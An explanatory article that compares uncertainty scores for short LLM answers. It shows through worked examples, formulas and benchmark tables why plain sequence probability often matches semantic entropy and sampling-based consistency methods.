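# Why sequence probability rivals semantic and sampling-based uncertainty scores on short answers

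## The scores being compared, worked on one question

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. The text reads fluently whether or not it is true, so research on uncertainty quantification tries to give each answer a number that is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. This number can come from the probabilities the model computed while writing the answer, or from asking the same question several more times and checking, usually with a second model, whether the answers mean the same thing. Repeated asking takes roughly ten times as much computation. Yet on questions with short factual answers, the number based on the model's probabilities often predicts errors about as well as the one based on repeated asking. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, whose token probabilities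 anyone can read.

The usual reason for wanting an uncertainty score is that a system can abstain when the score is high and pass the case to a person, which matters most where mistakes are serious, as in healthcare (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*). The system could instead warn the user or look the answer up (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). All of these uses depend mainly on the order of the scores. The answers most likely to be wrong should get the highest scores, but it does not much matter whether a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% chance of error.

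### From tokens to the probability of an answer

At every step the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the question $x$ and the tokens already written. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that make up an answer $y$ gives its sequence probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and some invented figures. Suppose the vocabulary has a token for a bare space, and that "Sydney" is a token with its space already built in. The model's first step puts 0.80 on the bare space and 0.20 on Sydney. After the bare space it puts 0.875 on Canberra and 0.125 on Melbourne. Canberra is then a two-token answer with probability 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70, Sydney has 0.20, and Melbourne has 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.10. (The sum leaves out the marker that ends an answer, which real systems also have to generate.)

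Researchers mostly work with the negative logarithm of these probabilities, because it turns a long product into a sum. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Less probable answers get larger values, so Canberra is 0.357 nats, Sydney is 1.609 and Melbourne is 2.303.

The maximum sequence probability, or MSP, is the probability of the model's most likely answer string:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_{y}\, p(y \mid x)$$

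The sequence probability here is 0.70. Some papers report it as 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 and others as −ln 0.70 = 0.357 nats, so that a higher score means more uncertainty. Both scores rank questions in the same order.

Finding the most probable string exactly is infeasible for a real model, because vocabularies now contain well over a hundred thousand tokens and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) therefore proposes G-NLL, which uses greedy decoding to pick the most probable token at each step and then sums the negative log probabilities of those tokens.

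$$\text{G-NLL}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t}\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

For Australia, greedy decoding picks the bare space and then Canberra, which is also the most probable sequence, so G-NLL equals the true minimum of 0.357. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sequence, though. If the first step put 0.55 on a token that led to two answers equally, and 0.45 on a token that led to only one, greedy decoding would choose an answer with probability 0.275 and miss the one with probability 0.45. Aichberger and colleagues simulated distributions small enough to enumerate, with 20 tokens and four steps, and found that greedy decoding came close to the true maximum with high probability. Real vocabularies are far larger, so this result is reassuring but doesn't settle the question.

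G-NLL requires no extra generation if the system already decodes greedily, but it does require access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

Perplexity is a close relative that divides out length:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\log p(y \mid x)\right)$$

Canberra, with two tokens, has a perplexity of exp(0.357 / 2) = 1.195. Dividing by the token count corrects for the fact that every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, which makes long answers look improbable merely for being long. Whether this correction is desirable depends on whether long answers really are more often wrong. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) applied the same normalisation to an entropy score in *Semantic Uncertainty*. It had no effect on TriviaQA, where nearly all reference answers are very short, but a large effect on CoQA, where their length varies.

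### Scores that look at the other answers

MSP ignores how the remaining 0.30 is spread. Predictive entropy takes it into account by averaging the negative log-probability over all the strings the model might produce:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x)$$

For Australia this is 0.70 × 0.357 + 0.20 × 1.609 + 0.10 × 2.303 = 0.802 nats. It would be zero if Canberra had all the probability, and 1.099 if the three cities had a third each.

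The entropy has to be estimated because nobody can sum over every string. Malinin and Gales (2020), working on translation and speech recognition, set out the standard estimate in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*. It is the average negative log-probability of $N$ sampled answers. Ten samples of seven Canberras, two Sydneys and one Melbourne would give exactly 0.802. A draw of eight Canberras, one Sydney and one Melbourne is also quite likely, and would give 0.677 for the same model and question.

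Semantic entropy starts from a complaint about all of the scores so far, which is that they measure uncertainty about wording along with uncertainty about facts. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with a model that answers a question about France with "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). The entropy over strings is 0.94, but over meanings it is only 0.33. Their procedure samples several answers and then sorts them into meaning clusters, putting two answers together when each entails the other in the context of the question. It adds up the probabilities within each cluster $c$ and takes the entropy over clusters:

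$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)$$

In the Australian example each city has one wording, so the three clusters have the same probabilities as the three answers, and semantic entropy is again 0.802. Farquhar and colleagues also use a discrete version for models whose probabilities are unavailable. It replaces $p(c \mid x)$ with the fraction of samples that fall in the cluster.

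Sorting the answers into clusters needs a second model, and Kuhn and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter entailment classifier. Ten samples make 45 pairs, or 90 checks when each pair is checked in both directions, although comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster reduces the number considerably. Kuhn and colleagues argue that the checks take little time compared with generating the answers, since one check is faster than generating one token with the main model. Farquhar and colleagues used the much larger GPT-3.5 for the same task, which weakens that argument somewhat. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment checks by grouping answers according to their distance in an embedding space, where texts are represented as lists of numbers.

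Consistency scores go further and can discard the probabilities altogether. They take $M$ sampled answers, give each pair a similarity $g_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, and summarise the resulting table. The similarity can come from an entailment model or from plain word overlap, which needs no extra model. One widely used summary, from the family introduced in *Generating with Confidence* (2023), is the degree-matrix score:

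$$U_{\text{Deg}}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} g_{ij}$$

The samples are seven Canberras, two Sydneys and one Melbourne. If similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 otherwise, the double sum is 49 + 4 + 1 = 54, and the score is 0.46. Counting the clusters, which gives 3, is cruder but still informative. In the TriviaQA experiments by Kuhn and colleagues, ten samples contained 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

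The degree-matrix score and both entropies describe the question: they come out the same whichever city the system finally shows the user. G-NLL describes one answer. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, use a consistency score that also does this, by comparing the samples only with the answer $y_*$ that the user will see:

$$U_{\text{cons}}(y_* \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1 - g_{*i}\right)$$

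For Canberra it is 0.30, since three samples in ten disagree. Had the system shown Sydney, it would have been 0.80.

The table gives each score for the Australian question, assuming ten samples that split into groups of seven, two and one. The sampling methods need the answer being tested as well as the ten samples, so the table lists them as "1 + 10".

| Score | Value | Answers generated | Checks by another model |
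|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.70 | 1, if the search finds the best string | none |
| G-NLL | 0.357 nats | 1 | none |
| Perplexity | 1.195 | 1 | none |
| Predictive entropy | 0.802 nats | 1 + 10 | none |
| Semantic entropy | 0.802 nats | 1 + 10 | up to 90 |
| Degree-matrix score | 0.46 | 1 + 10 | 90, or none with word overlap |
| Disagreement with the given answer | 0.30 | 1 + 10 | 10 or more, or none with word overlap |

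The LM-Polygraph benchmark rates the computational demand of semantic entropy as "high", while *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rates it as "medium". Both rate MSP as "low".

### How researchers grade a score

The values in the table are on different scales, so there is no sense in comparing 0.357 with 0.46. What researchers compare is how well each score sorts right answers from wrong ones over many questions. Suppose a model has answered five questions, the Australian one among them, and some rule or judge has marked the answers:

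| Question | G-NLL | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | right |
| B (Canberra) | 0.357 | right |
| C | 0.70 | wrong |
| D | 1.20 | right |
| E | 2.10 | wrong |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six right-wrong pairs. The score orders five of them correctly, all except D and C, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

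The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, asks instead how much better the remaining answers get as the system throws out the most uncertain ones. Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, a study of programs that turn sentences into meaning graphs, spell out the calculation. Sort by uncertainty, drop the worst answers one by one, and record the average quality of what is left. With all five answers kept, accuracy is 0.60. Dropping E raises it to 0.75, dropping D lowers it to 0.67 (D was right), and after C goes it stays at 1. The average of those five readings is 0.803. An oracle that always dropped wrong answers first would average 0.870, and random dropping would average 0.600. Then

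$$\text{PRR} = \frac{0.803 - 0.600}{0.870 - 0.600} = 0.75$$

Zero means no better than random and 1 means perfect. A negative value means that the score discards good answers before bad ones.

PRR figures are comparable only between papers that draw the curve the same way. Malinin and Gales draw it differently. In their version, each rejected answer goes to a human who supplies the right one, and the curve tracks the error over the whole set. On the same five questions, their version gives a PRR of 0.67. When answers are marked only as right or wrong, this PRR always equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

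PRR has the advantage of accepting graded quality scores, such as a similarity of 0.6 to the reference answer. AUROC needs a cut-off between right and wrong, and Vashurin and colleagues complain that this choice has been fairly arbitrary. Both measures depend on the correctness function, the rule or model that marks the answers.

### What counts as a short answer

Most of the short-answer results come from three question-answering datasets and from multiple-choice tests. TriviaQA contains trivia questions that the model usually has to answer from memory. CoQA contains conversational series of questions about a passage. Natural Questions, mostly used in a version named NQ-Open, contains real Google Search queries. The multiple-choice results come mainly from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, the reference answers average 4.3 tokens for TriviaQA, 4 for CoQA and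 3 for MMLU, compared with about 30 for one-sentence news summaries and 129 for worked solutions to school maths problems.

A chat model tends to answer in a sentence even when the reference answer is short, so researchers have to make it answer briefly. Vashurin and colleagues put five solved examples before each TriviaQA and MMLU question and capped the output near the length of the longest reference answers. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025) uses the instruction "Answer the following question as briefly as possible". The main experiments by Farquhar and colleagues include both TriviaQA and NQ-Open, but the prompt asked for a complete sentence and the answers averaged 96 characters. Their short-phrase results are in the supplement. TriviaQA results from two papers may therefore concern quite different outputs.

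### The puzzle

Semantic entropy merges answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", which likelihood counts as rivals. This should give it an advantage wherever people ask questions in ordinary language. Early papers seemed to confirm this, but Aichberger and colleagues point out that several influential ones, including both semantic entropy papers, left the plain probability of a single answer out of their baselines. When researchers included it, the advantage on short answers often shrank to little or nothing. The LM-Polygraph team found MSP hard to beat on short outputs, and *CoCoA* reports that methods combining probabilities with sampled meanings sometimes lose to much simpler ones. However, Ou and colleagues, who tested 21 methods on trivia, maths and programming tasks, rank two consistency scores best overall. Still, generating ten extra answers and running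 a second model on them should bring a clear improvement over multiplying the token probabilities of one answer, and on short answers it often doesn't.

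## What comparisons on short answers have found

### The missing baseline

Much of the early evidence for semantic entropy came from experiments in which its main probability-based rival was predictive entropy. The two semantic entropy papers left out single-answer scores, and so did other work. Aichberger and colleagues list seven papers that they say left them out, including SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against further samples from the same model, and kernel language entropy, which refines semantic entropy by allowing for degrees of similarity. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark paper, Vashurin and colleagues also write that many studies neglect maximum sequence probability (MSP) in favour of entropy scores that often do worse.

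The complaint is slightly overstated. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) note in *Probabilities Are All You Need* that the SelfCheckGPT paper did use averages and maxima of token log-probabilities as baselines. Both are computed from a single answer, though neither is the plain product of the token probabilities. Other papers included perplexity but no unnormalised score. Length normalisation makes little difference on short answers. When Aichberger and colleagues divided G-NLL by the number of tokens, its AUROC fell in all twelve of their short-answer comparisons, but only by 0.004 to 0.015.

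Omitting single-answer scores entirely matters more, because predictive entropy is a weak baseline. G-NLL outperformed it in the same twelve comparisons, by 0.018 to 0.066. A new method could therefore improve on predictive entropy by several hundredths, which would look like solid progress, and still do no better than the probability of one greedily decoded answer.

### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

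Vashurin and colleagues compared 28 uncertainty scores on the same answers, using the same code. The answers came from two base models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B v0.2, which were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They used up to 2,000 questions from each dataset, except MMLU, where they used 100 per subject.

MMLU answers are simply right or wrong. For CoQA and TriviaQA the benchmark uses AlignScore, a trained model that rates how well one text supports another. The authors give it the model's answer as the supporting text and the reference answer as the claim, so that a correct answer with some extra explanation still gets a good mark. The table shows the PRR of seven scores. (The captions in the paper say "PRR 50%", which presumably means that the rejection curve stops once half of the answers are gone.)

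| Score | Stable LM, CoQA | Stable LM, TriviaQA | Stable LM, MMLU | Mistral, CoQA | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Perplexity | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Degree-matrix score, entailment | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
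| Degree-matrix score, word overlap | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Average ROUGE-L overlap of samples | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Maximum sequence probability (MSP) outperforms both predictive entropy and semantic entropy in every column. Its lead over semantic entropy is large on MMLU but small on CoQA and TriviaQA, at 0.02 to 0.05. The paper reports an error of about 0.01 for each figure.

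The degree-matrix score, by contrast, beats MSP on CoQA and TriviaQA for both models, by 0.02 to 0.09, when an entailment model supplies the similarities. With plain word overlap it is roughly level with MSP, so much of its lead seems to come from comparing meanings rather than from sampling itself. But on Stable LM the score keeps part of its lead without a second model when it uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share.

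On MMLU the order reverses. MSP is the best of all 28 scores for Stable LM. For Mistral it ties for second at 0.47, just behind claim-conditioned probability at 0.48. Claim-conditioned probability swaps each token for the model's likely alternatives and measures how much of the probability goes to those that preserve the meaning. The paper's text also ranks MSP second on CoQA for Mistral, but this slightly overstates its position, because two scores tie for first at 0.35 and MSP ties with ROUGE-L overlap at the next value.

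Averaged over the three datasets, MSP and the entailment-based degree-matrix score are nearly tied, at 0.453 and 0.450 on Stable LM and 0.477 each on Mistral. MSP does better on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, but the degree-matrix score leads by 0.08 on Stable LM and 0.03 on Mistral when MMLU is left out of the average. An average over "short question answering" from this benchmark therefore depends partly on the share of multiple-choice questions in it.

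Vashurin and colleagues suggest that sampling methods do so badly on multiple choice because the few permitted options and very short output leave little room for diversity among the samples. This is plausible for Mistral, but it can't fully explain the result for Stable LM. Mean token entropy, which averages the model's uncertainty at each step of one answer and needs no samples, gets 0.45 on MMLU with Mistral and 0.08 with Stable LM. Something about the way Stable LM spreads its probability on these questions seems to make entropy scores in general less reliable.

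They recommend probability-based scores for shorter answers because these often match the sampling methods with far less computation. The table supports this for semantic entropy. For the degree-matrix score, the choice depends on whether the reduced computation is worth a loss of 0.02 to 0.09 in PRR on open questions.

### The G-NLL study

Aichberger and colleagues compared G-NLL with five entropy scores: predictive entropy, semantic entropy, length-normalised versions of both, and discrete semantic entropy. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which is a state-space model rather than a transformer. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SVAMP, a set of elementary maths word problems.

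Each competing method used ten sampled answers per question. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are, was chosen separately for each dataset by testing three values on held-out questions. This tuning gave the competing methods a small advantage, since G-NLL has no settings to tune.

The study marks the same short answers in two ways. The first accepts an answer if its F1 word overlap with the reference exceeds 0.5. F1 combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The second uses Llama-3.1 70B as a judge. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets. "Best rival" is the one of the five entropy scores with the highest AUROC in that row under that marking. An asterisk means that G-NLL was significantly better than it at the 5% level.

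| Model | Semantic entropy, F1 | Best rival, F1 | G-NLL, F1 | Semantic entropy, judge | Best rival, judge | G-NLL, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, base | 0.775 | 0.804 | 0.824* | 0.690 | 0.719 | 0.726 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.805 | 0.814 | 0.838* | 0.704 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, base | 0.793 | 0.803 | 0.820 | 0.718 | 0.722 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.790 | 0.799 | 0.792 | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.699 |
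| Falcon Mamba 7B, base | 0.809 | 0.828 | 0.843* | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.728 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 | 0.689 | 0.711 | 0.719 |

G-NLL comes first in ten of the twelve comparisons, but only three of its leads are statistically significant, and all three depend on F1 marking. Its average lead over the best rival is 0.013 with F1 and 0.005 with the judge. The judge-marked results are effectively a tie, since their standard errors range from 0.011 to 0.024.

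Comparing G-NLL with the best of the five entropies is a demanding standard, because nobody knows in advance which one will perform best. G-NLL's average lead over ordinary semantic entropy is 0.031 with F1 and 0.019 with the judge.

G-NLL's advantage varies by dataset, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, it has the highest AUROC in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and marking method. On NQ-Open, it has the highest in only four, with one tie, and under the judge's marking it is highest outright for only one of the six models. It trails by the most on SVAMP, where the AUROC for the instruction-tuned 70B model is 0.713 with G-NLL and 0.762 with discrete semantic entropy. The SVAMP figure is noisy because the test set has only a little over 300 questions, but the weaker NQ-Open results are based on more than 3,600. TriviaQA, the most common test in this literature, is also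 the dataset on which G-NLL compares best with the other scores here.

The paper also reports the accuracy of a system that answers only the 80% of questions it is most certain about. Under the two markings in the table, choosing those questions by G-NLL instead of by the best entropy score changes accuracy by between a loss of 0.4 percentage points and a gain of 1.5. Most users could not tell the difference in accuracy, but G-NLL would lower the computing bill.

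A large gap in the study is that it compared G-NLL only with entropy scores, not with the consistency scores that beat MSP on TriviaQA and CoQA in the LM-Polygraph benchmark.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers still report gains over the earlier scores on short answers. Unless a paper included unnormalised sequence probability among its baselines, its gains don't bear on the finding that sequence probability rivals those scores.

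Nguyen and colleagues did include it. Their own method, PRO, also uses only probabilities, but it takes them from several answers. It generates ten candidates, keeps the $K$ most probable, with probabilities $p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_K$, and computes

$$\text{PRO}(x) = -\log p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

The formula is easier to read after some rearrangement:

$$\text{PRO}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i \;-\; \Big(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\Big)\log p_K$$

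The first part is what the kept answers contribute to predictive entropy. The second part accounts for the remaining probability as if every other string were as likely as the least likely kept answer. If the kept answers are the $K$ most likely, no other string can be more likely than that, so PRO is a lower bound on the true entropy. With $K = 1$, the formula reduces to the quantity that G-NLL approximates.

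A threshold $\alpha$ sets how many answers PRO keeps. In the Australian example, a threshold of 0.05 keeps all three cities, and PRO equals the full entropy, 0.802. A threshold of 0.15 drops Melbourne and lowers PRO to 0.73. At 0.4, the recommended default when there is no data for tuning, only Canberra remains and PRO is 0.357, the same as G-NLL.

They tested PRO on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, with five open models of 2 to 40 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Falcon families. An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3. The average AUROCs were:

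| Score | Average AUROC over 15 model-dataset pairs |
|---|---|
| PRO | 0.739 |
| Negative log-likelihood of the top answer | 0.715 |
| Semantic density | 0.709 |
| Degree-matrix score | 0.695 |
| Average token log-likelihood | 0.646 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.618 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.600 |

Semantic density, the strongest of the meaning-based scores here, measures how close in meaning the other sampled answers are to the given one. Plain sequence probability performs slightly better on average and beats it in eleven of the fifteen pairs. Sequence probability also beats the degree-matrix score in eleven pairs and semantic entropy in all fifteen.

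PRO's average lead of 0.024 over sequence probability somewhat overstates its advantage. About two thirds of the lead comes from one model, Llama 2 13B, on two datasets, where PRO raises the AUROC from 0.684 to 0.802 and from 0.600 to 0.716. Over the other thirteen model-dataset pairs, the average gain is about 0.009. Unlike sequence probability, PRO also had a threshold tuned for each pair on roughly 100 labelled questions. The chosen values range from 0.05 to 0.90.

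The top answer's probability can still be a poor measure of uncertainty for a particular model, such as Llama 2 13B. On TriviaQA, adding the second most probable answer raises that model's AUROC from 0.684 to 0.795. For Gemma 2B, using any fixed number of answers above one gives a worse result than using only the top answer.

The low figures for the two entropies may also be partly due to how the answers were generated. Nguyen and colleagues used diverse beam search, which favors answers that differ from each other. This suits a method that needs a list of probable alternatives, but it means the entropy scores are based on answers that misrepresent the model's normal output. The degree-matrix score used ordinary random samples.

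*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) introduces EVSE, a method that fixes a defect in the usual way of computing semantic entropy. The usual procedure samples a few answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which discards any information about the answers it didn't sample. The paper's comparison did not include plain sequence probability.

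One example of the problem is a question about whose coronation William Walton's march "Crown Imperial" was written for. The five sampled answers hold 80% of the total probability in one scenario and 40% in the other, but their relative probabilities are the same. Rescaling therefore gives both scenarios the same semantic entropy, although the model is clearly less sure in the second. EVSE assigns the missing probability to "any possible answer" and also allows for vague answers, since "queen elizabeth" could mean more than one queen. It rises from 1.83 bits in the first scenario to 2.20 bits in the second.

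But the probability of the most likely answer, "george vi", is 0.4 in the first scenario and 0.2 in the second. Plain sequence probability alone would have distinguished the two, so its absence from the seven baselines is conspicuous.

The nearest substitute among those baselines is the total probability of the answers missing from the sample, but it behaves quite differently from MSP. Suppose a model gives Canberra and Sydney a probability of 0.5 each. Five samples will usually include both cities, leaving no unobserved probability, so this score would indicate complete confidence, whereas MSP would be 0.5.

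The experiments cover ten models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four datasets, with five samples per question, 500 questions per test and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. EVSE wins significantly more often than each of its rivals over the 40 combinations of model and dataset, but the margins are modest. In the paper's detailed results for Llama 2 7B and the instruction-tuned Falcon 40B, EVSE beats semantic entropy in seven of eight tests by 1.0 to 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, while the confidence intervals extend 2 or 3 points either way. The significance test also treats the 40 combinations as independent, even though they share models and questions.

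So EVSE probably improves on semantic entropy when there are few samples, but the results don't show whether it beats the probability of one answer. Testing this would have taken almost no extra work. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues already generated one extra answer per question to grade, using a very low temperature, and such an answer is usually close to the greedy one.

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, provide less direct evidence. They study short answers that a model writes after reading five retrieved passages. They train a small separate model to predict how useful each passage is to the answering model, and use the highest predicted usefulness as a measure of confidence in the answer. Across six datasets and five instruction-tuned models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, this measure matches or beats sampling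 methods that need more computation. Simple scores from token probabilities, such as perplexity, predict correctness only "up to a certain extent". The result suggests that when the prompt contains the evidence, a score that needs little computation can improve by using that evidence as well as the answer. Unlike sequence probability, the method needs labelled training data for each answering model and task.

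*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) combines a systematic review with a test of seven methods on three datasets. Its main findings concern calibration, meaning whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Abbasli and colleagues report that recent models are both overconfident and underconfident, and that miscalibration gets worse on Natural Questions. These findings neither support nor undermine the parity result, which concerns only how the scores rank answers.

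### Larger and newer models

G-NLL's margin over the best rival is smaller on Llama-3.1 70B, the largest model in these comparisons, than on the 8B version in all four combinations of training stage and marking method. For the instruction-tuned model, G-NLL falls behind the best rival at 70B, with the margin dropping from 0.024 to −0.007 with F1 and from 0.013 to −0.010 with the judge. These differences are small compared with the errors, and two sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend. But most people use instruction-tuned models, and this is the largest one tested, so it would be wrong to assume that G-NLL compares as well with its rivals on much stronger systems.

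Model size also shows no consistent effect in the results from Nguyen and colleagues. On TriviaQA, sequence probability has a higher AUROC with Falcon 40B (0.765) than with Falcon 11B (0.668), but on the other two datasets it does worse with the larger model.

The evidence for commercial models is only indirect. Vashurin and colleagues included GPT-4o-mini but used only its text, not its token probabilities. They estimated the probability of the top answer from how often the most common string appeared among the samples, and compared this with discrete semantic entropy. On GPT-4o-mini, the two methods had the same PRR on all three datasets (0.31 on CoQA, 0.57 on TriviaQA and 0.29 on MMLU). On the instruction-tuned versions of Stable LM and Mistral, semantic entropy scored at most 0.03 higher.

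This suggests that merging different wordings of the same answer adds little on short answers, even for a commercial chat model. It doesn't show that one answer is enough, because the counting needs samples. Other scores did better on GPT-4o-mini. The best consistency scores reached 0.36 on CoQA and 0.60 on TriviaQA, and the model's stated confidence reached 0.44 on MMLU.

### How far the finding goes

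The three studies that included unnormalised sequence probability provide 33 comparisons with predictive entropy and semantic entropy: six from LM-Polygraph, twelve from the G-NLL study and fifteen from the PRO paper. Sequence probability scores higher than predictive entropy in all 33 and higher than semantic entropy in 32. The exception is the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 70B when the judge grades the answers, where semantic entropy scores 0.004 higher.

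The count is less decisive than it looks because many of the leads are within the margin of error, the twelve G-NLL comparisons come from six sets of answers marked twice, and the PRO paper may have put the entropies at a disadvantage. Most of the comparisons also use word overlap to mark answers, which may favour likelihood. A safer conclusion is that sequence probability usually does at least as well as these two entropies on short answers from open-weight models of 2 to 70 billion parameters.

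Sequence probability often matches predictive and semantic entropy, but this does not hold for sampling methods in general. Whether it can match the best consistency score depends on the model and the questions. Against the degree-matrix score, it wins 13 of 21 comparisons. It loses all four on CoQA and TriviaQA in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, where grading does not depend on word overlap, and wins both on MMLU. The ranking by Ou and colleagues is consistent with these results.

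## Why the scores agree when an answer has one main wording

If a model has only one wording for each possible answer, there are no paraphrases to merge, so semantic entropy equals predictive entropy. The probability of the most likely string is then also the probability of its meaning. Short answers are often close to this case, which probably explains much of why merging adds so little on them.

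### When every string is its own meaning

Multiple choice is the clearest case. Suppose the Australian question comes with three options, A for Canberra, B for Sydney and C for Melbourne, and the model replies with a single letter. One forward pass (one run of the model over the prompt) gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including the three letters. If these are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, MSP is exactly 0.70. Greedy decoding always finds the most probable answer because there is only one step. Both entropies can also be computed exactly from the same probabilities, at 0.802 nats, whereas sampling ten letters would only estimate them.

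This works only if the model answers without reasoning first. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* that when the model does reason first, the answer's probability is a sum over all the reasoning it might have written.

Free text behaves like multiple choice when no two strings share a meaning. In the France example from Kuhn and colleagues, replacing "It's Paris" with "Rome" leaves no answers with the same meaning to merge, so the entropy over strings and the semantic entropy are both 0.94.

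The two entropies had slightly different PRRs in the LM-Polygraph results for MMLU. An exact calculation over single letters would have made them identical, so the difference presumably comes from sampling and the grouping step.

When a question has only two possible answers, MSP joins the agreement too. If the more probable answer has probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

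With two possible answers, the entropy has slope $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is negative whenever the top probability $p$ is above one half. The entropy therefore falls as $p$ rises, from 0.673 nats at 0.6 to 0.611 at 0.7 and 0.325 at 0.9. Entropy and top probability always rank such questions in the same order of uncertainty, so they have the same AUROC. With three or more possible answers, the orders can differ because the remaining probability can be spread in different ways.

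Multiple choice has its own wording problem when researchers score the text of each option instead of its letter. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where the listed option is "computer" but the model is also likely to write "PC". The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so any probability given to "PC" lowers the score of "computer", even though both words name the same thing. Scoring letters mostly avoids this, although a tokenizer may still have separate tokens for a letter with and without a leading space.

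### Splitting Canberra in two

If the model writes its answer freely, it might split Canberra's probability between two wordings, with 0.35 on "Canberra" and 0.35 on "It's Canberra", while Sydney and Melbourne stay at 0.20 and 0.10. Canberra's total is still 0.70, so the model's uncertainty about the capital hasn't changed.

| Score | One wording for Canberra | Two equal wordings |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.70 | 0.35 |
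| −ln MSP | 0.357 nats | 1.050 nats |
| Predictive entropy | 0.802 nats | 1.287 nats |
| Semantic entropy | 0.802 nats | 0.802 nats |

Predictive entropy rises by 0.485 nats, which is 0.70 × ln 2. Two equally likely wordings carry ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of uncertainty, and the choice between them comes up 70% of the time. In general, the chain rule for entropy splits predictive entropy into two parts:

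$$H(x) = SE(x) + \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, H(y \mid c, x)$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about wording once the meaning is fixed. It can't be negative, so predictive entropy is always at least as large as semantic entropy. The two are equal only when each meaning has a single wording.

The drop in MSP from 0.70 to 0.35 illustrates the standard complaint against likelihood. In the *CoCoA* paper, Vashurin and colleagues argue that the probability of a meaning should be summed over all its possible phrasings, which is impossible with a single sample. They are right about the probability, and 0.35 is far too low as an estimate of the probability the model gives Canberra. But halving an answer's score doesn't necessarily change its place in a ranking.

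### When rewording reverses the order

The condition for a reversal takes a few lines of algebra. It is a derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem. Let $P$ be the probability of the top meaning cluster, and let $w$ be its wording share, the fraction of that probability held by the cluster's most likely string. Assume for now that the most likely string overall belongs to the most likely cluster. Then

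$$\text{MSP} = P \times w$$

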